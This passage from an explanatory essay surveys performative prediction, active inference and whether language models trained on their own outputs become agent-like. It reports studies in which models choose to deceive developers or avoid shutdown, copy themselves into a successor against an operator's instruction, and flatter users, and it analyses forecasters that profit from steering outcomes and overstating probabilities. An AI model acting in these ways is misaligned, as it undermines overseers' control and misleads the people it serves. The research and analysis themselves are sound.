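| Human neurons (11 cultures) | 138 | Yes, t = 10.44 |
| Neurons given no information about the ball (20 cultures) | 42 | No |
| Electrode arrays with growth medium but no cells | 80 | No |
| Simulated random noise | 38 | No |

If these t values come from paired comparisons of sessions, the improvements are roughly 0.6 standard deviations for mouse neurons and 0.9 for human ones. The p-values probably overstate the certainty, because each culture contributed about a dozen sessions that are not independent. Human cultures also began worse than the empty arrays and the random noise, so part of their gain was recovery from a poor start. But in the last 15 minutes, both kinds of culture had longer rallies than all the controls.

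The cultures still played poorly. In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025), they averaged about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, and nearly every rally ended in a miss. They also seemed to relearn the game in each session.

In a further 486 sessions, Kagan and colleagues varied what followed a miss:

- With unpredictable pulses, the cultures improved (t = 7.48).
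- With a matching period of silence before the ball restarted, they did not improve significantly, but later in the session they outperformed the cultures that received no feedback.
- With no feedback, the ball simply bounced and play continued. These cultures did not improve, even though they still received the ball's position.

The silent condition is a small-scale version of the dark-room problem. If the cultures had sought quiet for its own sake, they should have learned to miss the ball. Kagan and colleagues point out that the ball restarts in a random direction after the silence, so continuing to hit it is still the more predictable option.

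Their measurements of surprise fit the theory less well. They used the entropy of the cells' firing as a stand-in for surprise. As they expected, entropy rose after unpredictable pulses. But when they adjusted for the number of spikes, it was even higher after silence, although the cells learned less with silence than with the pulses. They call their results "interesting and supportive" but not conclusive.

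Hits and misses also differed in more than predictability. The pulses after a miss had twice the voltage of those after a hit and continued for 40 times as long, so cells that only avoided strong or prolonged stimulation would also have learned to hit the ball. *Learning by Stimulation Avoidance (2016)* describes simulated networks that learn to avoid stimulation without predicting their input. However, avoidance does not easily explain the results of the silent condition, where a miss switched the stimulation off and so should have become more attractive. A better test would keep the strength and duration of the pulses after a miss but deliver them in a fixed pattern, so that only their predictability changed.

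A reward-learning account also predicts the main result if the burst after a hit acts as a reward or the random pulses after a miss act as a punishment. Kagan and colleagues themselves suggest such a mechanism, in which the burst may stabilise the connections that were active when the paddle hit the ball, and the pulses may disrupt the connections that led to a miss.

Public criticism focused on the paper's language. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), thirty neuroscientists challenged the claim that the cultures showed intelligent and sentient behaviour. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant "sentience" in a technical and deflationary sense. The original paper had defined it as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive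 internal processes. An expert comment published by the Science Media Centre (2022) described the behaviour as simple circuit responses. Under the paper's definition, the behaviour could be both sentient and a simple circuit response, but neither description establishes why the cultures improved.

*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour (2023)* reproduced the experiment in a simulation. After 512 observations (about two minutes of simulated time), an active inference agent had learned to avoid misses because they led to ambiguous states with high expected free energy. The simulation shows that an active inference agent can produce this behaviour, but the simulated agent plans ahead, and the experiment gives no direct evidence that the cultures do.

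Khajehnejad and colleagues later compared the cultures with three deep reinforcement learning programs, giving each program 70 rallies to match the length of a culture's session. The cultures had longer rallies than all three programs in the last 15 minutes, and cultures of human neurons improved the most. The programs overtook the cultures after much more training. The cultures therefore needed less practice, but this doesn't show that they were minimising surprise, because deep networks that start from scratch learn slowly whatever their objective. A closer comparison would be with a simple rule that strengthens the connections active before a hit, tested over the same 20 minutes.

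## When a prediction changes what it predicts

The cultured neurons that played Pong changed their own later input by moving a paddle. A pure predictor, which is trained only to predict its inputs and has no built-in preference about what they should be, has no such means of acting. Its predictions can still affect its later inputs if people act on them.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a lender estimates that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself false, as when drivers hear that a road will be clear and so many take it that it jams.

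The standard theory of machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replace this source with D(θ), the distribution of data that results when people use a model with parameters θ. They then define

performative risk of θ = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

The parameters θ affect both the model's predictions and the data in this formula. If a learning procedure takes both effects into account, the predictor can learn to influence the world in ways that make its predictions more accurate. A procedure that accounts only for the effect on predictions can only settle on parameters that fit the data they produce.

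### One bank, two ways of learning

Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If the forecast is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.05. If the forecast is 0.5 or more, they withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.99. Two forecasts, 0.05 and 0.99, are self-consistent, meaning that each matches the probability it brings about.

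Retraining means fitting the forecast to the latest outcomes, publishing it, and repeating. If the first forecast is 0.4, depositors stay calm, 5 per cent of the banks fail, and the forecast settles at 0.05. If the first forecast is 0.6, 99 per cent fail, and the forecast settles at 0.99. Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast that retraining leaves unchanged performatively stable. Retraining never compares the two stable forecasts, so how many banks fail depends on the first forecast.

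Now suppose the learning process also credits the forecaster for errors it avoids through its effect on depositors. The two forecasts then compete on expected log loss, which is the average surprise of the outcome under the forecast:

| | Forecast of 0.05 | Forecast of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure that follows | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Expected log loss | 0.199 | 0.056 |
| Where retraining must start to end here | Below 0.5 | 0.5 or above |

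The credited forecaster chooses 0.99, whatever its first forecast was, because a collapse is easier to predict. Surprise-minimising agents tend towards familiar states for a similar reason. The forecaster's loss does not include the harm to depositors. If calm banks failed only 0.5 per cent of the time, the expected loss for a calm forecast would be 0.031, and the same forecaster would choose that forecast instead, so the banks would probably survive.

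Under the behavioural definition of goal-directedness, retraining resembles the ball in a bowl. A forecast moved from 0.05 to 0.3 returns to 0.05, but one moved to 0.6 does not. The credited forecaster reaches the same state from any starting point, like the robot that could lift the ball over a barrier.

### The term that retraining leaves out

A little calculus shows what the credit adds. Let p be the forecast, q the probability of the event, and L the expected loss. If q depends on p, then

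dL/dp = ∂L/∂p + (∂L/∂q) × (dq/dp)

The first term is the change in loss from changing the forecast while the world stays fixed. Retraining in small steps uses only this term. The second term is the change in loss from the forecast's effect on the world. It has the same form as the rule for action in active inference, with dq/dp in place of ∂s/∂a. A retrained predictor therefore has the equivalent of perception without action, and crediting it for its influence adds the equivalent of action.

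Perdomo and colleagues use a coin whose bias depends on the forecast to illustrate the difference between a self-consistent forecast and the one with the lowest loss. With one choice of numbers, the chance of heads is 0.6 plus a fifth of the forecast. Repeated retraining from a forecast of 0.5 gives 0.70, then 0.74, and settles at 0.75, where the forecast equals the chance of heads. But the expected squared loss is lowest at a forecast of 0.833, where the chance of heads is 0.767. The loss is 0.183 there and 0.188 at 0.75, because the higher forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. At 0.75, the slope of the loss is zero if the coin's bias is held fixed, but the forecast's effect on the bias contributes −0.1, so raising the forecast slightly still lowers the loss.

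Scoring rules score forecasters according to their forecasts and the outcomes. A rule is proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. This guarantee assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

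Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, dropped that assumption. They proved that for any strictly proper rule, there are situations where only one forecast is self-consistent but another scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. The credited forecaster in the bank illustration is honest only because small changes to its forecast don't affect depositors.

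Their own example is a smoother bank run, in which the chance of a run after a forecast p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Retraining moves the forecast away from 0.6 until it settles at 0.1 or 0.9, where the outcome is equally easy to predict. A forecaster judged by the quadratic score, a common proper rule, would score best by reporting that a run is certain, although the chance of a run after that report is 94.6 per cent. Under the logarithmic score, the best report is about 0.97, and the true chance is then about 0.94. Under both scores, the forecaster gains by making a run more likely and by overstating its chance.

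Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes. The best-scoring report was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, out of a possible 1.41 or so. Because the worlds were random and linear, this average can't be used to estimate how far a real forecaster's reports would be from the true probabilities.

Better scoring rules help only a little. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that make the best report arbitrarily close to self-consistent. But the stakes under these rules vary enormously, so an error near two-thirds may lose vastly more points than the same error near one-half. The rules also give the forecaster a reason to prefer one self-consistent forecast to another. For three or more outcomes, no proper rule works in general. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) offers a simple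 class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model with two outcomes and audits.

Oesterheld and colleagues discuss the alternative of changing what the learning process rewards. If the process holds the outcome probabilities fixed while choosing a forecast, as retraining does, it leads to self-consistent forecasts without optimising which one it reaches. These forecasts are honest but can still cause harm. In the bank example, retraining from 0.6 still ruins the banks.

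### Where retraining ends up

Retraining does not always converge. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if the loss is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and if a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Without these conditions it may still converge, as in the bank illustration, where the response to the forecast jumps at 0.5. But suppose a forecast below 0.5 for a traffic jam sends drivers onto the road and makes a jam 90 per cent likely, while a higher forecast keeps them away and makes it 10 per cent likely. Retraining then alternates between 0.9 and 0.1, because no forecast matches the probability it produces.

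Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers models that strongly influence their data. In his example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and shows videos with higher predictions more prominently. Watch time is the sum of a part that depends on the video's quality, which he calls the stable signal, and a part proportional to the prediction. If quality contributes 10 minutes and each predicted minute adds two, an initial prediction of 5 minutes becomes 20 after retraining, then 50, then 110, growing without limit.

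Hardt's remedy is a penalty on large predictions. The update becomes

next prediction = (quality + β × current prediction)/(1 + δ)

where β is the strength of the influence and δ the size of the penalty. For positive β, retraining converges whenever δ is greater than β − 1. With β = 2 and δ = 4, the prediction for this video settles at 3.3 minutes from any starting point, and a video with twice the quality settles at 6.7. The predictions end up proportional to quality, so in this model the platform's early guesses leave no lasting trace.

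However, the predictions are not accurate. People watch the first video for 16.7 minutes, five times as long as predicted. Hardt notes that the penalty moves the resting point, and he shows how to calculate the influence and the quality from two successive updates. The ranking is also reliable only if the influence is equally strong for all videos. With the same penalty, a video with a quality of 10 and an influence (β) of 4 settles at 10 minutes, ahead of a video with a quality of 20 and no influence, which settles at 4.

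Chance can also move a predictor towards surroundings that are easier to predict. Suppose the bank forecaster updates after every bank, moving its forecast 30 per cent of the way towards 1 if the bank failed and towards 0 if it survived. Two unlikely outcomes in a row are enough to carry a settled forecast across 0.5. While depositors are calm, the next two banks both fail with probability 0.0025, whereas during the panic the next two both survive with probability 0.0001. The forecaster therefore leaves the calm state about 25 times as readily as it leaves the panic, and over a long period it spends most of its time forecasting collapse, although nothing has rewarded it for doing so. So even if a predictor ends up in predictable surroundings, its training may not have credited it for its influence.

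### Three conditions for steering

A pure predictor learns to steer the world only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Its outputs affect its later inputs, or the outcomes on which it is scored.
2. The effect falls within what the learning process credits. Some process must score the predictor on errors that its own outputs have changed, and keep whatever made those errors smaller.
3. The system can represent its influence or stumble on it.

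The bank example shows why the third condition is separate. A credited forecaster that starts at 0.4 and makes only tiny adjustments would move down to 0.05 and stay there. Near 0.4 its forecast has no effect on depositors, so dq/dp is zero and the second term is also zero. To discover the panic, it would have to try a forecast above 0.5 or already have a model of how depositors react.

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* argues that even a predictor with only a rough outside view of itself could produce self-fulfilling prophecies, for instance if it believed that extremely accurate predictors exist.

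### Training on a fixed dataset

A model trained on a fixed dataset fails the second condition. A language model, for example, may well influence what people write after its release, so *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) treats its outputs as actions. But if people wrote all its training text before training began, none of its training losses depended on text it had generated.

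*How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this consequence-blindness and distinguishes it from two other properties that people also call myopia, neither of which applies to ordinary language model training. One is ignoring the future altogether. A model predicting the next move in a chess game does better if it works out how the opponent will reply, so training encourages it to look ahead.

Language models process text in small pieces, and the calculations made for one piece remain available for later ones. Training therefore adjusts the earlier calculations partly to improve later predictions, not only the next one. A model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". The model may give up a little accuracy on the next word for more accuracy on later ones, which is easy to mistake for steering.

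A toy model in a comment on the essay shows why training a model to predict text does not teach it to favour text that is easy to predict. Suppose the first word of a text is A or B with equal probability. After A the second word is always the same, and after B it is hard to guess. A system that could choose the first word would choose A to make the second easier to predict. In training, the second word follows the first word that is actually in the text, whatever the model predicted. Raising the predicted probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the average loss on the first word from 0.69 to 1.20 without making the second word any easier to guess. Training therefore does not push the model to favour A.

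The argument is sound, but it concerns the training procedure, and the essay accepts that the trained model may still behave differently. A model can learn to imitate people who plan and seek power, and it will then produce similar plans even without any incentive to make its own predictions easier. The argument is also weaker when the training data include text that models have generated or influenced.

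### Incentives that a change of training reveals

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested the second condition directly. They say an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve a system's performance, and hidden if the system would not learn that behaviour however long it trained. An engineer who mistakes a hidden incentive for an absent one may reveal it by changing the training method.

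In the first test, a system predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. If both have a variance of 1, a forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on one number and removes 1 from the expected squared error on the other at the next step.

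The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point in the current round and subtracts a whole point in the next. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues still wanted the program to defect, because they had instructed it to count only the current round.

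Systems trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. The results changed when the researchers added population-based training, in which many copies learn in parallel and copies of the best 20 per cent periodically replace the worst 20 per cent. With large populations, the systems often sacrificed present performance to make their future easier. Each copy still learned in the same short-sighted way, but selection between copies rewarded this behaviour, because copies that had improved their own surroundings scored better and survived.

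An action can also get credit for its later effects by accident. Krueger and colleagues trained a program by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action, and set it to ignore all future reward. It still cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. A program that usually repeats its last move mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. Its estimates for the two actions therefore stay close, although defecting always gives more reward in the current round.

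The researchers' remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefits the next to arrive. This reduced the undesired behaviour to nearly normal levels in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20 per cent with ten learners and very frequent selection. The remedy works only if a learner's influence takes effect after it has moved on, so it would not help with the bank, where the forecast changes the outcome it is scored against.

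Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service in which users grew more interested in whatever topic the system showed them and visited less often if they disliked the topics. Population-based training made the system more accurate and changed the users faster. Among learners that were right more than 60 per cent of the time, it also changed users more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. The users would have drifted anyway, because the drift was built into the simulation. The experiment therefore shows that selecting among learners can speed up such a process, but not how common it is in real services.

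These tests are harder to apply to a language model. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a proposal by one of the paper's authors, points out that a model may cooperate with its future self only because it imitates people who would. The proposal's preferred test would first fine-tune the model to maximise only its immediate reward in the game. If the model still cooperated, the author would consider that fairly strong evidence of danger.

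Selection may also happen inside a single predictor. In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a company's staff argue about whether their prediction machine will manipulate the world. A mathematician says that training only pulls its outputs towards what happened, which is the argument for settling. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, whose traders profit by being right when others are wrong. A part of the machine that competed like this would gain from causing events that only it could predict, so the machine might make the world more surprising to everyone else.

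Demski does not endorse any of the characters' views, and nobody has shown that trained networks contain such competitors. Oesterheld and colleagues offer some reassurance about markets. In their model, the market's forecast ends up close to self-consistent if each trader has little weight, because no trader can then change events much by moving the price.

The people who choose between predictors can also supply the missing credit. Suppose a newspaper editor hires several forecasters, each covering its own group of banks, and all of them learn by plain retraining. Some settle at 0.05 and others at 0.99. At the end of the year the editor keeps the forecasters with the lowest loss, which are those whose banks collapsed. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* observes that a history of accuracy seems to be a reason to trust a predictor even when nobody knows why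 it succeeds. Here the editor would need to know what depositors would have done after a different forecast, which the record of past forecasts doesn't show.

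## Language models and the loop between output and training

Training a language model on a fixed dataset does not reward it for its influence on the world. But developers keep training new models on newer text, some of which exists because of earlier models. In an April 2023 blog post, *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, Kulveit and Hadshar argued that this feedback could gradually turn a pure predictor into something closer to an active inference agent. Kulveit and colleagues made the argument more formally that November.

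Both were responding to a popular view of language models as simulators, which can continue a text as almost any author would but have no aims of their own. Kulveit told Filan he worried that people were basing ideas about safety on this view. He thinks it describes an unstable state, because a predictor will start to behave like an agent once enough of the effects of its output feed back to it.

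### From prediction to action

The argument starts from the claim that a language model has a generative model trained to reduce prediction error. In pretraining, the longest stage of training, the model processes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the training procedure adjusts the model to give the next token a higher probability. The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. This is the same quantity as surprise in active inference, so text corresponds to sensory input and training corresponds to perception.

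The input is strange by human standards. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to different speakers and different years. A listener who heard that someone had drawn a sword would not know whether the scene came from history, a fantasy novel or a video game. They suggest that this ambiguity explains some hallucinations, in which a model presents false information as fact.

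Kulveit and Hadshar next claim that a language model's outputs act on the world of text, which they call "borderline obvious". People post the model's text online, carry out plans it suggests and pick up ideas from it, and other software takes its output as input. The claim is borderline obvious if acting only means having effects, but a weather forecast also acts on the world in that sense.

On this account, the effects of a language model's output are slow to feed back into its learning, whereas people who move a hand see it move at once. In 2023, developers trained a new generation of models about once a year, and little information about one model's effects reached the training of the next. Kulveit and Hadshar are moderately confident about this step in the argument.

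They label the last step speculative. If the gap closes, they expect models to learn more about themselves. They also expect a model's predictions to make the world more like what it predicts, because training could favour computations that lower the loss by changing the world.

### An explanation that spreads

Kulveit and Hadshar illustrate the last step with a model that comes up with a very good explanation of a mathematical formula. Many users learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs. The next model trains on those texts, and training strengthens whatever computation produces the same explanation. They stress that the model doesn't need to want anything for this to happen. They prefer to describe the model and the world as a dynamical system in which each makes the other more like itself.

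Suppose that 10 per cent of texts about the formula use the new explanation, that each new model reproduces the mix in its training data, and that readers repeat the new explanation twice as often as the old one. The ratio of new to old then doubles with every generation of models. After five generations, the new explanation appears in 78 per cent of the texts. If readers repeated both equally often, its share would stay at 10 per cent.

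The explanation in this example spreads because readers like to repeat it. A catchy falsehood could spread in the same way, and neither has to make text easier to predict. The example shows that a model's output can change what text exists even if the model wants nothing, but not that the world will move towards whatever lowers the model's loss, because nothing in the example credits a model for prediction errors that its influence prevented.

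*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) makes the same point about pretraining in general. A defender of the 2023 argument could reply that credit may arise between training runs, if developers continue the lines of models that predict new text best. This selection pressure is probably weak, because a model that made the internet more predictable would make it equally predictable for every competitor that trains on it.

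### Three routes to a closed loop

Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways in which a model's effects could return to its training, from the loosest loop to the tightest:

1. People publish a model's outputs online, and developers leave them in the training data for the next model.
2. Developers use conversations with users to fine-tune later versions of the same model. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples.)
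3. The model learns continuously, with its outputs and the users' responses serving directly as a training signal.

A loop is tighter if the effects of a model's output return sooner or make up more of the training data, or if successive models share more of their weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Kulveit and colleagues expected companies to tighten the loop because customers want models that adapt quickly and act independently.

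The April post also mentions live internet access, which gives a model a kind of fast memory. The November paper describes web search as only a minimal version of the loop, because searching doesn't change the model's weights.

The paper adds that successive models must be similar enough to "self-identify" with one another, because the model that produces a text is usually not the one that later learns from it. The loosest route, publishing text online, makes this difficult, since the text is as likely to be used to train a rival company's model as a successor of the model that wrote it.

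### Finding oneself on a security camera

Kulveit and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why a closed loop should increase self-awareness. A person whose only sensory input comes from dozens of security cameras is trying to find themselves in the footage. If they knew their own hair colour, they could look for someone who matched, but it would be far more effective to wave a hand and see which figure waved. A model that learns only from existing text cannot act and observe the result in this way.

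Filan pointed out that the person could instead look for the desk with all the monitors on it. Kulveit agreed that such clues help, but thought they were slower and less reliable than acting. Language models have many such clues because the internet contains a lot of text about language models. A model could learn from this text to describe itself correctly without observing any effect of its outputs, so a correct self-description is not evidence of a closed loop.

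### Tokens that return within a conversation

Filan also questioned whether the loop is open. A language model writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text so far and predicting the next token from the result. Each token seems to be an action whose outcome the model perceives immediately.

Kulveit largely accepted this. He said the loop does close during a conversation, but works like a short-term memory that the model never stores. He guessed that a model gets its deepest abstractions from pretraining and would struggle to learn about cause and effect afterwards, though he called this very speculative. He would not be surprised if models became better at understanding who they are over a long enough conversation.

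Filan is right that a loop exists, since the model's later predictions depend on its earlier outputs. The model can therefore influence its own input, but pretraining did not reward it for doing so.

### Mistaking one's own output for evidence

The returning tokens can also mislead a model about causes. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one. A model that learns from watching the expert will correctly predict a prize whichever box the expert opens.

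Now the model has to choose, without knowing where the prize is. It picks a box at random and then treats its own choice as though the expert had made it. It predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. To avoid it, the model has to treat its own choice as an intervention, which carries no information about where the prize was beforehand:

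P(prize in box 1 | the model chose box 1) = P(prize in box 1) = ½

The error can persist despite contrary evidence. In another of their examples, one of five slot machines pays out 75 per cent of the time and the rest pay out 25 per cent. The expert picks the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. If the model mistakes its own choice for the expert's, it takes the choice as evidence that the chosen machine is the best, and multiplies the odds of that against any one other machine by six. A loss should cut those odds to a third, but the combined effect is to double them. In two of three sample runs, the model mostly played a wrong machine. When it treated its choices as interventions, it ended up favouring the best machine in all three.

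In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give the example of a language model that outputs "Maxwell" as a guess at who wrote a research paper. The name is then part of the text the model continues. In the training data, a name in that position usually came from someone who knew the author's identity, so the model may go on to elaborate on Maxwell's authorship.

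Kulveit and colleagues compare this confusion to delusions of control, a psychiatric condition in which people cannot distinguish their own actions from outside influences. They suggest that marking which text came from the model and which from the user could help.

The problem also affects the loosest of the three routes. Ortega and colleagues warn that training a model on its own text, once that text enters the dataset, will only confirm its delusions. A closed loop could therefore make a model more confident without making it better informed. They add that the effect is small when the rest of the text gives the model most of what the expert knew.

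Douglas and colleagues tested a remedy by retraining a small model on its own attempts to open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten settings were the same in every game and five changed. The model had learned from experts who always knew the code, so it predicted that the lock would open after its own guesses too. The researchers then trained it on its own games, labelling those in which it did not find the code as failures. The divergence between the predicted and actual chance of opening the lock fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but the model's success rate barely changed, from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent.

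The two results are compatible because each guess in the padlock game came back with its consequences, while generated text on the internet often comes back without any sign of whether it was right.

### When retraining makes a predictor more capable

Douglas and colleagues also describe a game in which a model becomes a better agent when it is retrained on its own actions. The player chooses a heart or a diamond three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, only a third of winners start with a diamond. A model trained on these games to predict how a winning game would go therefore usually starts with a heart, as if its later choices would be poor.

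If the model then learns from its own winning games, each round of retraining doubles its odds of starting with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1 and then to 2:1. In an experiment with noughts and crosses, two rounds of this retraining raised a model's average score when playing first from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

This supports the claim that training a predictor on its own output can make it more agent-like. But Douglas and colleagues supplied the goal by asking the model to predict winning games, so the results do not show what prediction alone would produce.

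### How far the loop has closed

The loosest route from model output to training already exists. Šekrst (2026) notes in *Who Put the I in AI?* that the OLMo 2 models, whose developers publish their training data, were pretrained on a corpus that includes transcripts of AI assistants. The Pile, an older corpus, dates from before such transcripts were widely available.

Companies have also used the tighter routes from output back to training, at least in part. In May 2025 OpenAI explained that it had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal when training an update to its GPT-4o model. It had already withdrawn the update because the model flattered users. That September Cursor, which makes a code editor, described retraining its autocomplete model several times a day on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. Both companies fed users' reactions back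 into the same line of models, but they did so through rewards, whereas the 2023 argument concerns a model that only predicts.

There is some evidence that chatbots change how people speak. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues reported in 2024 that speakers in academic talks on YouTube used words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", more often after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that a chatbot helped write.

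Even if language models influence people's wording, people may not fully adopt the models' habits. Suppose a language model uses a certain phrase 90 per cent of the time and people use it 50 per cent of the time. If language models adjust to people nine times as fast as people adjust to them, both settle at 54 per cent under the two-rate model used earlier for body temperature.

AI predictions can also influence choices. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), people played five rounds of a game in which they could take one box or two, and after each round they learned what an AI had predicted. The AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, although the AI did not learn or change how it made predictions. The increase came from people who faced an AI that always predicted they would take both boxes. In the usual version of this game, that prediction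 leaves one box empty, so these people may have learned that taking both paid better. Either way, the prediction made them more likely to take both boxes.

### Training on text about AI

For a model's effects to return through the internet, text about AI has to change the models trained on it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether it does by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on different mixtures of text. They filtered out most discussion of AI for one model. For two others, they added invented documents about AI systems behaving badly or well, which made up about 1 per cent of the training text.

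They then presented each model with situations that an AI assistant might face and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
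| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that extended to situations the documents did not cover, while the effect of the bad examples was small and limited to the situations covered. Random guessing would select the misaligned action half the time, so the rise from 45 to 51 per cent could also mean that the model's answers became closer to random.

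Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same further training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model previously trained on text about aligned AI still chose the misaligned action only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model previously trained on text about misaligned AI now did better than the ordinary one.

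The experiment is good evidence for one half of the loop, that training text affects the model. It does not test the other half, whether the model's behaviour affects later training text, because other models wrote the added documents on the researchers' instructions.

Text can also affect which things a model treats as itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) tests this with models fine-tuned on statements about what they are. The models then favoured protecting whatever the statements had identified as the self. Some chose to copy it into a successor against an operator's instruction, but only if the statements described a self that could exist in several places at once. This suggests that a description could be enough to meet the condition that successive models identify with one another. The evidence is preliminary, because the study used one training run per experimental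 condition and asked models to choose between stated options instead of observing what they did.

### Models that give the wrong name

Kulveit told Filan that, by this argument, language models other than ChatGPT should by default take themselves to be ChatGPT, because most text about language models concerned ChatGPT. He added that this already seemed to be happening, so his prediction was partly an explanation after the fact. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes several forms of this confusion, including models that name the wrong developer or claim another model's abilities.

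Language models have continued to misidentify themselves. In a survey from March 2026, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, 36 of 102 models named a different model at least once. DeepSeek V3 claimed to be ChatGPT, and Kimi K2.5 claimed to be Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6, when asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT in one case and DeepSeek in another. A later survey of 190 models, *Who do LLMs self identify as*, found that about 60 per cent gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1 per cent of its answers.

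These errors suggest that text by or about one model ends up in the training data of others. They do not show how it got there, since developers can also deliberately fine-tune a model on a rival's answers. They are also evidence against a simple version of the 2023 prediction, because here the text fed back into training gives models false information about themselves.

Šekrst traced where models' statements about themselves come from, using two families of small models and 66 snapshots taken during pretraining. Although OLMo 2's pretraining text contains assistant transcripts, speaking as an AI became its default only after fine-tuning on example dialogues. That stage used about 0.6 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in pretraining. When the prompt lacked the usual chat formatting, the models mostly reverted to their earlier behaviour. The largest model had only 1.4 billion weights,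 and larger ones may learn more about themselves from pretraining.

A model can also learn to describe itself as a typical assistant without learning anything about its own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models give generic descriptions of how they would act. Fine-tuning can teach a model to predict its own behaviour, but the same training changes that behaviour, so the predictions may describe an earlier version of the model.

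What models say about themselves is weak evidence for Kulveit's prediction. Konrad found in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* that misleading examples in the prompt could change models' reports about their internal states without changing the states themselves. A better test would measure whether a model responds differently to its own output, without relying on its self-reports.

### Recognising their own text

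Asvin G. and Lindsey made such a measurement. They had five models from different developers answer the same 20 questions, then recorded the entropy of each model's next-token predictions as it read its own answers and the other models'. Every model had lower entropy, meaning more confident predictions, on its own answers than on any other model's. The difference was between 0.1 and 0.4 nats for models with about 70 billion weights and almost absent for models with about 2 billion, which makes Šekrst's results from small models less informative about large ones.

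Pretraining alone did not produce the effect. For one model, OLMo-3, Asvin G. and Lindsey could compare successive stages of training:

- After pretraining, the model responded to its own text much as it did to other models' text.
- After fine-tuning on example dialogues, it was more confident on its own text, but only when the text appeared as the assistant's reply.
- After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the effect also appeared outside the assistant's reply.
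- After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the effect grew somewhat larger.

The result after pretraining fits the 2023 argument that a system trained only to perceive has little need to model itself. The next two stages are harder to reconcile with that argument. They used text that the model had not generated, so recognition emerged before the model had learned from any consequences of its own outputs.

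Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest an explanation that requires no concept of self. Training only on the assistant's replies may make a model more confident when predicting them. Even a pretrained model makes more confident predictions after unsurprising text, and a model's own text is unsurprising to it, so the two effects could reinforce each other. This would be a form of recognition, but much less than the self-awareness that Kulveit and colleagues predicted.

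### Reinforcement learning as a rival explanation

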